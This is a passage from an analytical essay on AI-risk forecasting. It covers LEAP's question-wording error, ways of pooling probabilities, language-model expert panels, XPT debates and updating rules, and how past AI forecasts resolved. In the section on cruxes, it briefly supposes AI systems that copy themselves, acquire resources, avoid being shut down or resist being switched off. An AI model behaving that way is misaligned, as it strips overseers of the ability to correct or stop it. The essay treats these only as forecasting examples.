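FRI used a related idea in the LEAP question that asked panelists to predict how the panel would vote in 2030 on whether AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", which FRI first reported as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

A forum user spotted the mistake, and titotal set out why it matters. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her expected share is

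0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%

which is her best answer if FRI scores the squared error, as titotal says it does. So Dana's answer would overstate her credence by nearly half. In the other direction, a panelist who shared her view of the panel and answered 23% would have a credence in rapid progress of only about 11%.

The panelists may not have done any of this arithmetic. The question took up three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. The 23% is probably a mix of vote forecasts and people's own credences. FRI's own footnote mistakenly described yet another question, the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", and respondents could surely have made similar mistakes.

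FRI corrected the wording but defended the design, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone decides in 2030 whether it happened, and that the panel is a reasonable judge. Karger added that the format helps with stubborn people, because a panelist who will call progress rapid no matter what happens can still make a useful prediction of how everyone else will judge it.

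These are good reasons to include a question that FRI can score, but they don't justify leaving out the simpler question of how likely each scenario is. titotal suggested asking panelists that directly, and then separately how the panel will vote. The direct answers can't be scored, but readers would know what they mean. The forum user who noticed the error also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, with household robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher. Someone who expected far less would still have to choose "slow" as the closest match, and may have raised their expectations after reading it.

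The damage to LEAP as a whole is small, since this was one of 18 questions and titotal accepts that FRI's main findings have other support. Unfortunately, it was the question closest to what most readers want to know, and correcting the report can't reveal what the panelists meant.

### Combining the answers

Once the answers are in, the organisers usually want a single figure. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The mean is 7.0%, and the median is 1%. The geometric mean of odds, the average that Froolow chose, converts each probability to odds, multiplies them, takes the cube root because there are three, and converts back:

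(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0136, which is a probability of 1.3%

The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of seven. The table shows how each responds when one forecaster becomes more extreme.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 60% | 20.4% | 1% | 2.4% |
| One in a trillion, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.0014% |
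| 0%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0% |

As in Froolow's case, the mean is the right betting price for someone who thinks one of the three forecasts is correct but has no idea which. A minority with alarming forecasts can raise it a lot, which is sensible if the minority might know something. But the mean depends almost entirely on the highest forecast, so a single careless or exaggerated answer can determine the result.

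Medians resist that kind of distortion and are easy to explain. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the median of its forecasters' medians. But a median doesn't reflect how far the forecasts on either side are from it, and medians for rival outcomes may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide 100% between slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 10/70/20 and 20/10/70. The median for each scenario is 20%, so the medians add up to only 60%.

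The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether forecasters apply Bayes' rule before or after pooling their forecasts. Suppose all three forecasters learn of an incident with a likelihood ratio of 10. The geometric mean gives 12% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 27% if they update first and 43% if they pool first. A defender of the arithmetic mean would reply that 43% is correct, because the incident is also a reason to trust the most worried forecaster more.

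Its weakness is its sensitivity to very small numbers. One forecaster who says one in a trillion lowers the pooled figure about a thousandfold, and one who says zero reduces it to zero. Some XPT participants, mostly superforecasters, gave exactly 0% for extinction. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves those answers out of its averages, on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident. Leaving them out is understandable, but it raises the pooled risk by removing the least worried participants.

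For forecasts between about 20% and 80%, the pooling methods usually give similar answers, so the choice between them matters little. For small risks, the choice affects the answer. If organisers publish every individual forecast, readers can choose a method themselves, and the spread from 0.1% to 20% is more informative than any of the three summaries. The method also affects forecast dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey of 289 machine-learning researchers, puts human-level machine intelligence at 2060 using the median of the parameters of each person's fitted curve. Other ways of pooling shift the date somewhat.

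Pooling works because people's errors partly cancel. They cancel only if they point in different directions. Suppose each forecast is the truth plus a bias *b* that everyone shares, plus an individual error with variance *v*. If the individual errors are independent, the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of

*b*² + *v*/*n*

Recruiting more people shrinks the second term but not the first. Grace and colleagues surveyed almost four times as many researchers in 2023 as in 2022, and the confidence band around their average narrowed, which they attribute to the larger sample rather than to greater agreement. The narrower band is even weaker evidence that the average is correct. Similarly, if FRI had surveyed 91,200 graduates instead of 912, it would presumably still have found about 5% with one question and about 1 in 15 million with the other, though with more precision.

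### Language models as expert panels

Human panels are expensive, so some researchers have begun replacing the experts with language models. Murray and colleagues are exploring this because few people know both AI and a subject like the economics of ransomware. Lorenz and Fritz automate the whole Delphi procedure. A model takes on several personas with different expertise, all given the same evidence. Each persona gives an estimate with reasons, another copy of the model summarizes the responses anonymously, and the personas revise their estimates.

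Lorenz and Fritz want to estimate quantities that have no known true values, such as the chance that an attacker with a certain AI model succeeds against a hospital. So they first checked their method against three public tests of hacking skill, which report how often various AI agents succeed. They hid one result at a time and had five personas estimate it from the others. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The correlation between the estimates and the true success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98.

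They also checked whether the panel was using the evidence. When they removed the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation on two of the three tests became negative. Restoring the names raised it above 0.9, and most of the improvement came from the agents' names. This shows that the models weren't just copying patterns in the numbers. The models may also have seen the results in training, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation because two of the tests came out after the models' training data ended.

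These results are impressive, but the problem was fairly easy, because estimating one agent's score from a table of similar agents is mostly interpolation. On one test, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents the panel could see. Forecasting the effects of a new AI system is closer to this case. The check also used only one round of estimates, so it provides little evidence about whether exchanging reasons, the point of a Delphi study, improves accuracy. The panelists were bad at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

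Lorenz and Fritz then used model panels to repeat three human-expert studies, two about AI-assisted hacking and one about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The panels agreed with the experts on most quantities. They differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the experts were also least sure.

In the ransomware study, the models' answers differed systematically from the experts'. The written reasons showed that the question didn't make clear what the panelists should take as given. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the models' estimates became consistent. Finding this out with a human panel would have meant persuading busy people to come back. Avoiding that difficulty is probably the best argument for the method at present. A team could test its questions on a model panel and fix the confusing ones before paying any experts. Such a test might have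 caught LEAP's problem.

Agreement with human experts is weaker evidence of a model's accuracy than it looks, because models learn from text people wrote, including experts' reports and published guesses, and may have absorbed the same mistakes. Five personas played by one model also share all of that model's biases, so those biases belong in the *b* term of the formula, not the *v* term. Using models from several companies would help a little, but they learn from much of the same text.

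A model panel can answer the same question many times for very little money. Someone could ask it for the probability of extinction by AI as a percentage, and then ask again with the lightning and the newborn president as examples. If the answers differed by a factor of thousands, there would be no reason to trust either. If they were close, the model would be more consistent than FRI's college graduates, but it could still be wrong.

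## Whether debate and new evidence change forecasts

If a credence is more than a fixed initial intuition, it should change when its holder encounters a good argument or relevant news. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has looked for such changes by having people who disagree about AI debate for months, and by asking one panel the same question nine months apart.

### Four months of argument in the XPT

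In the XPT, FRI's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was for the superforecasters and experts to converge on good forecasts. Participants had four months and good incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger and colleagues report that neither group materially changed the other's views. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 would have moved the median superforecaster from 0.38% to 3%. Apparently neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert found evidence that strong in the other group's arguments.

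This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks of forecasters as Bayesians. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesians start with the same prior and their credences are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal, even if each person has seen different evidence. The XPT participants probably didn't share a prior, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but one would still expect each side to treat the other's opinion as some evidence.

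Karger and colleagues argue that the result would be less puzzling if participants were trying to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where the answer would never embarrass them. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will be fairly harmless until it becomes very powerful.

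Another possible explanation is that people didn't engage much. One participant said that comments and messages became less frequent as the tournament went on. Another had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he wasn't ready to argue with them. Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

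### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

FRI ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, partly to find out whether more engagement would help. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT, and 11 people they expected to put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 10% (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). To find the second group, they started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

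The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

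They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
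| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move towards the other side. In the worried group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. But three of the six said they had done so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without the debate. Only one of the six credited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arose.

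At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. The worried participants knew the sceptics' arguments that many separate things would have to go wrong and that killing every human is difficult. The sceptics knew the worried participants' arguments that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI share human goals and that competition would make companies careless. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. That seems fair, although listing an argument is easier than seeing why someone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. Karger knows of no evidence that 1,000 hours would have worked where 80 didn't, though a critic can always argue that it would have.

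Projects like this, in which opponents agree on what evidence would settle their dispute and look for it together, are called adversarial collaborations. Participants seldom switch sides in other fields either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Those scholars could run a study together and look at the results, whereas FRI's participants were arguing about what would happen by 2100 and could not observe the outcome.

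### The search for a question that would change their minds

FRI therefore asked participants to find cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the best 33 into forecasting questions and chose four for closer study. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33. For each question, they gave the probability of the event and their probability of catastrophe if it happened. FRI calculated what their probability of catastrophe should be if it didn't.

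One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The figure is an average over possible outcomes, so it doesn't show how much the sceptics would respond to the finding itself. They gave the finding roughly a 1% chance and said it would raise their probability of catastrophe tenfold, from about 0.1% to 1%. Because they thought the finding so unlikely, that increase adds almost nothing to the average. If METR found no such abilities, their probability would fall only to about 0.09%.

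Some questions mattered more to individuals. At least half of each group had a question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a worried participant who gives the catastrophe a 25% probability and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower that probability to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the probability rises to 29.7%.

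However, the two sides mostly cared about different questions. The worried group's best cruxes concerned research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' concerned lethal new technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that reassured one side might therefore not change the other's forecasts. AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, a common topic of public debate, was a weak crux for both.

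Participants could also disagree about an answer once they had it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being switched off. Someone who already fears AI will imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic will imagine a minor incident that technically meets the criteria and will say in advance that it wouldn't change their forecast much.

### The differences that remained

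The two groups agreed more about the long run than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of thought by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The median sceptic also gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the median worried participant. But these outcomes included halving the population or making most people miserable, so some of the agreement comes from using a broader definition of a bad outcome.

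Much of the rest of the disagreement was about speed. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave a median of 2450.

The two groups also started from different assumptions that had little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted real examples.

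### Stubborn intuitions or missing evidence

These results could mean that the forecasts were never based on the arguments. On this reading, participants arrived with an intuition about how fast the world changes, defended it for two months and left with it unchanged. Some evidence supports this. The Forecasting Research Institute calls it notable that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Its researchers think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for good reasons, but they say they can't rule out conformity.

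The other interpretation is that both sides were reasonable and were waiting for evidence that debate couldn't supply. An argument that someone has already heard and accounted for has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so hearing it again shouldn't change a well-informed participant's forecast much. Someone whose credence is 0.1% also can't consistently expect to be persuaded. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance of their credence reaching 1%, it should already have been above 0.1%.

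Participants had stated these priors and could explain why the other side rejected them, so "unexamined" seems the wrong word. But stating a prior doesn't support it. Whether to compare AI with earlier technologies or with the arrival of humans is a choice of reference class, and participants didn't find a way to settle it in 80 hours of discussion. Both sides reasoned well once they had chosen a reference class, but they still made that choice largely by intuition.

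The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) will be able to check whether participants update as they said they would, because they recorded how far each answer would move them and most of the questions resolve by 2030. If METR reports the dangerous abilities and a sceptic who promised to move to 1% stays at 0.1%, that would be good evidence of a fixed intuition. Comparing the two sides' accuracy may help less, at least so far. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the XPT's experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions.

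### An hour that moved newcomers

People who are new to the subject change their minds much more easily. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk based on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised some counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similar if companies continued largely unimpeded.

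Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median exaggerates the shift, because 54 of them didn't change their answer and the mean rose by only 6 points.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
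| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates. A Bayesian would expect this pattern because the arguments were new only to the newcomers, but it would also appear if newcomers are easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares take the audience's growing confidence as a sign of real learning, yet an eloquent speaker can make people more confident of something false. A better test would have sent half the audience to an equally good speaker on the other side. If both halves had left agreeing with their speaker, the 12 points would be weak evidence about AI. The audience had also chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

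### What LEAP's panel changed in nine months

FRI's LEAP panel offers a test of whether forecasts change without organised persuasion. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panelists assigned probabilities totalling 100% to possible levels of AI's impact on society by 2040. The levels come from Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

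Multiplying each level by its probability and adding up gives a person's expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

The public's average rose by only 0.07, to 7.25. Superforecasters most often thought "technology of the decade" was the most likely level in the first survey, and "technology of the century" in the second.

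The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 after nine months of ordinary news, whereas four months of debate in the XPT had not narrowed it. The two results aren't fully comparable, because this question is about AI's importance and the XPT's was about extinction. A superforecaster can come to think AI is as important as electricity without thinking extinction is more likely. Still, the change suggests that superforecasters aren't simply attached to their first answers.

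It's hard to say how large a change of 0.20 is, because it could mean moving 20 percentage points from level 7 to level 8 or just under 7 points from level 7 to level 10, and the second would be a much bigger change of view. Individual answers were much less steady than the averages. While 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Some of those who moved further presumably had reasons for changing their forecast, but others may have forgotten their first answer. Asking a sample of panelists again after a week would show how much of the movement is noise.

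The average is more reliable, and it shows that the panel as a whole responded to something, but not whether they responded by the right amount or should have anticipated the change.

### Why one's expected future credence should equal the present one

Forecasters who can see a change coming should make it now. Joseph Carlsmith, whose six-step estimate of AI risk appeared earlier, gave an example in 2023 about GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly smart. If it is, they'll put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their credence today then has to be

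0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

A forecaster can consistently expect their credence to probably rise, as long as the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero. For example, an 80% chance of rising 8 percentage points balances a 20% chance of falling 32. FRI's worried participant also meets this condition, because a 20% chance of moving to 6.2% and an 80% chance of moving to 29.7% average to 25%, the participant's current forecast.

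People who break the rule can lose money. Suppose that in 2023 someone imagines that a frighteningly smart GPT-6 would leave their probability of catastrophe at only 20%. They agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30 if GPT-6 turns out that way. This looks like a good deal because they expect to value the ticket at $20. But when the model arrives, their probability is 50%, and they are willing to buy the ticket back for $50. If they do, they lose $20 whether or not the catastrophe happens.

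The rule also limits large changes. Nobody should see more than a 50% chance that their credence will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. It limits repeated swings too. Someone whose credence moves between 20% and 30% with their mood should have thought ten such round trips less than 0.5% likely. Carlsmith admits that his own worry varies from day to day. Katja Grace, the lead author of the survey of AI researchers, suggested to him that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that their number depends on which part. If so, the average of a month's answers may be a better guide to what someone believes than one day's answer.

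### How Carlsmith failed the test

Carlsmith's original 5% estimate for a catastrophe by 2070 included a 65% chance that people would be able to build the relevant kind of AI by then. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI can be built. This implied that, if he saw machines that outthink humans in science and strategy, he would on average be 92% confident of avoiding a catastrophe. Soon after publishing, he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he more than doubled his estimate.

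Carlsmith blames a gap between his explicit beliefs and his gut. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but he was still surprised at a gut level when he used the new ones. In April 2023 researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. This made him feel more inclined to think that he lives in a simulation, although a year earlier he would have said that somebody was very likely to build such a town. He compares himself to a recruit who would have agreed that trenches are horrible, but who fully understands this only when he is in one.

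People who expect to become more worried should raise their estimate now only if they expect their later judgement to be better informed and no less sound. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they'll think a crash far more likely once they are on the plane, but they would be wrong to raise their estimate now. Carlsmith trusts his future self on AI because he will have seen more of it by then, but he calls this a judgement call. The Harvard audience could tell from the talk's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, what the speaker would conclude. If they expected to come out more worried, they should either have been more worried already or have distrusted the effect of a good speech.

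### When a steady drift is legitimate

Carlsmith's essay also gives some reasons why forecasts can reasonably move in a predictable direction. Grace gave him the example of a passenger on a river boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and that one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. If the river is safe, there will be a sign a mile downstream. Most likely they will see no sign and their risk will rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive.

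A person who thinks general AI is likely and carries a modest risk is in the same position, and should expect to grow more worried as it approaches, then relax if it turns out well. But this can justify only a limited increase. Learning for certain that people could build the AI Carlsmith had in mind would have justified raising his estimate from 5% to about 8%. He ended up above 10%, so the waterfall example can't explain the whole increase.

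Readers of the essay raised another defence. A sensible forecaster can miss in the same direction for years, as market expectations of interest rates sometimes have, if rates follow a slow trend that is hard to tell apart from temporary movements. Each revision is unpredictable when the forecaster makes it, and the pattern is obvious only afterwards. Ann's credence, in the table of incidents, likewise climbed from 1% to 99% in four correct steps. Before the first incident, though, she should have given at most a 2% chance that it would ever reach 50%. A one-way record is therefore compatible with good reasoning, but it means that the forecaster was either surprised several times or wrong to begin with.

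A single rise in LEAP's averages is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because all the panelists saw the same nine months of AI news. Their shift is closer to one surprise than to 264 independent ones. Similar rises over the next several surveys would be stronger evidence, because by then the panelists could have noticed the pattern and allowed for it.

### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's longer timeline

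In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains that early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Some of his evidence came from AI companies. In one summer, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their daily use from about $1,000 to over $7,000. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But evidence from mathematics was especially important to him. Two years earlier, he had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that know so much about so many fields don't connect ideas to make new discoveries. In 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of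 important results in mathematics and computer science, and one system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

This is a better reason to change one's mind than a sudden feeling that AI is real, because Patel had named a missing ability in advance and then seen AI systems display it. He needs a further argument to get from mathematics to AI research. He thinks AI research suits current models even better, since companies mainly want to know whether a method works and don't need a deep theory of why. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without doing either. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he keeps some of his old doubts, maintaining that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a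 result.

"The better part of a decade" isn't a probability, so readers can't tell how strong he thought the new evidence was. If he originally meant a 15% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and now means 60%, the evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of 8.5. Moving from 35% to 60% would require a ratio of only 2.8.

Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI that improves AI research can set off an explosion of progress without many more chips or much new data. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years and says the evidence doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo gives it over 50%. AI's success in mathematics shows what better models can do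 with a well-defined problem, but it doesn't settle the disagreement because it doesn't show how far research can go on a fixed supply of chips.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts differ by a factor of at least four in odds. That is far less than the difference between FRI's two groups, and both men think the world needs a plan either way. They also won't have to wait until 2100 for evidence that should bring their forecasts closer. For example, Kokotajlo might put 35% on an explosion in 2027 and 20% on one in 2028, for a total of 55% before 2029, while Erdil puts 5% on 2027 and 10% on 2028, for a total of 15%. If 2027 passes without an explosion, Kokotajlo should drop to 31% and Erdil to about 11%, which would halve the gap between them from 40 percentage points to about 20.

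## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Kokotajlo and Erdil may not know for a year or more whose forecast is closer to the truth, but some older forecasts about AI can already be checked. Most concern test scores, mathematics and the pace of progress, and they have been too low more often than too high.

### The first results from the XPT

By mid-2025 FRI knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT, its 2022 tournament. They covered AI tests, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. On four of them AI did much better than most participants had expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that occurred:

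| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The four results weren't independent. Language models improved much faster than people expected in 2022, and anyone who missed that was likely to miss all four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would give about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, a likelihood ratio of 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI. Counting the results as one or two surprises is safer. The ratio on any single question is between 2 and 4, which is modest support for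 the experts.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

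Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. On AI, the experts did better. This counts against the advice in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They wrote that anyone who trusts the XPT's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because past research found that domain experts forecast less well.

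Participants clearly had some relevant knowledge, since FRI's sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. If the question is whether some unprecedented attack will occur within two years, a sensible person might say 3%, while the no-change rule gives 0% and gets a perfect score if nothing happens. The same rule would have done terribly on the four AI tests, where even the participants' forecasts of improvement were too low. A forecaster who used it on every question would have had a good average score but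 missed the most important development in the set.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend. No method of averaging could have fixed the underestimate of language models, because nearly everyone shared it.

### Accuracy and views about extinction

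The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the XPT's 38 short-range questions and their beliefs about any of the long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. If the most accurate participants had mostly put the probability of extinction by AI near 3%, for example, that would have been a reason to prefer the experts' median to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

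Skill on short-term questions may still be relevant to long-term ones. Thirty-eight questions on about six subjects give only a noisy measure of skill. If luck accounts for much of the difference between participants' scores, even a real link between skill and views on extinction would look weak. For now, though, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3% and someone who puts it at 0.38% can both cite accurate forecasters who agree with them.

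More XPT questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% probability, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09. Many such questions would have to resolve "no" to provide much evidence about which group's confidence was better justified.

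### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters hardly differed from the experts. Their median for 2030 was 20.5%, against the experts' 20.4%, according to FRI's interview with Mayland.

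The experts' estimates varied widely around these medians. A quarter of the experts thought there was at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter thought it was 10% or less. For 2040, the highest tenth of estimates were 95% or more and the lowest tenth were 10% or less.

In their written reasons, panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis's remark about DeepMind's progress, which had also influenced Mayland. They pointed to AI's rapid progress on Olympiad and research-level questions. Panelists with low forecasts replied that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take an entire career. Several thought AI would need an entirely new design to solve one. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute as saying in June 2025 that people were "very far away from AI being able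 to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems.

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about a year after the survey. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by an internal system that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes this as a fluid that can "blow up". OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

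The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company had set the model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems a week earlier. It quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

Hassabis's remark had been a good clue. Press reports had identified his problem as Navier–Stokes, and the proof came about two months later than the year and a half he had suggested. But a different company found the proof, so the timing is better evidence that the problem was within reach than that Hassabis knew what DeepMind was about to do.

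On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day independent mathematicians had used several proof-checkers to confirm that every step is valid.

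### Why the 2027 question may still resolve "no"

FRI's question is whether the Clay Mathematics Institute regards a problem as solved, and the institute works slowly by design. Someone who remembers only the headline numbers would miss this and say that experts gave a 10% chance of success by 2027 and AI succeeded more than a year early.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out further steps after the two-year wait that Mayland noticed. The institute decides whether to convene a special committee, which reports "within a reasonable time", and then decides whether to award the prize.

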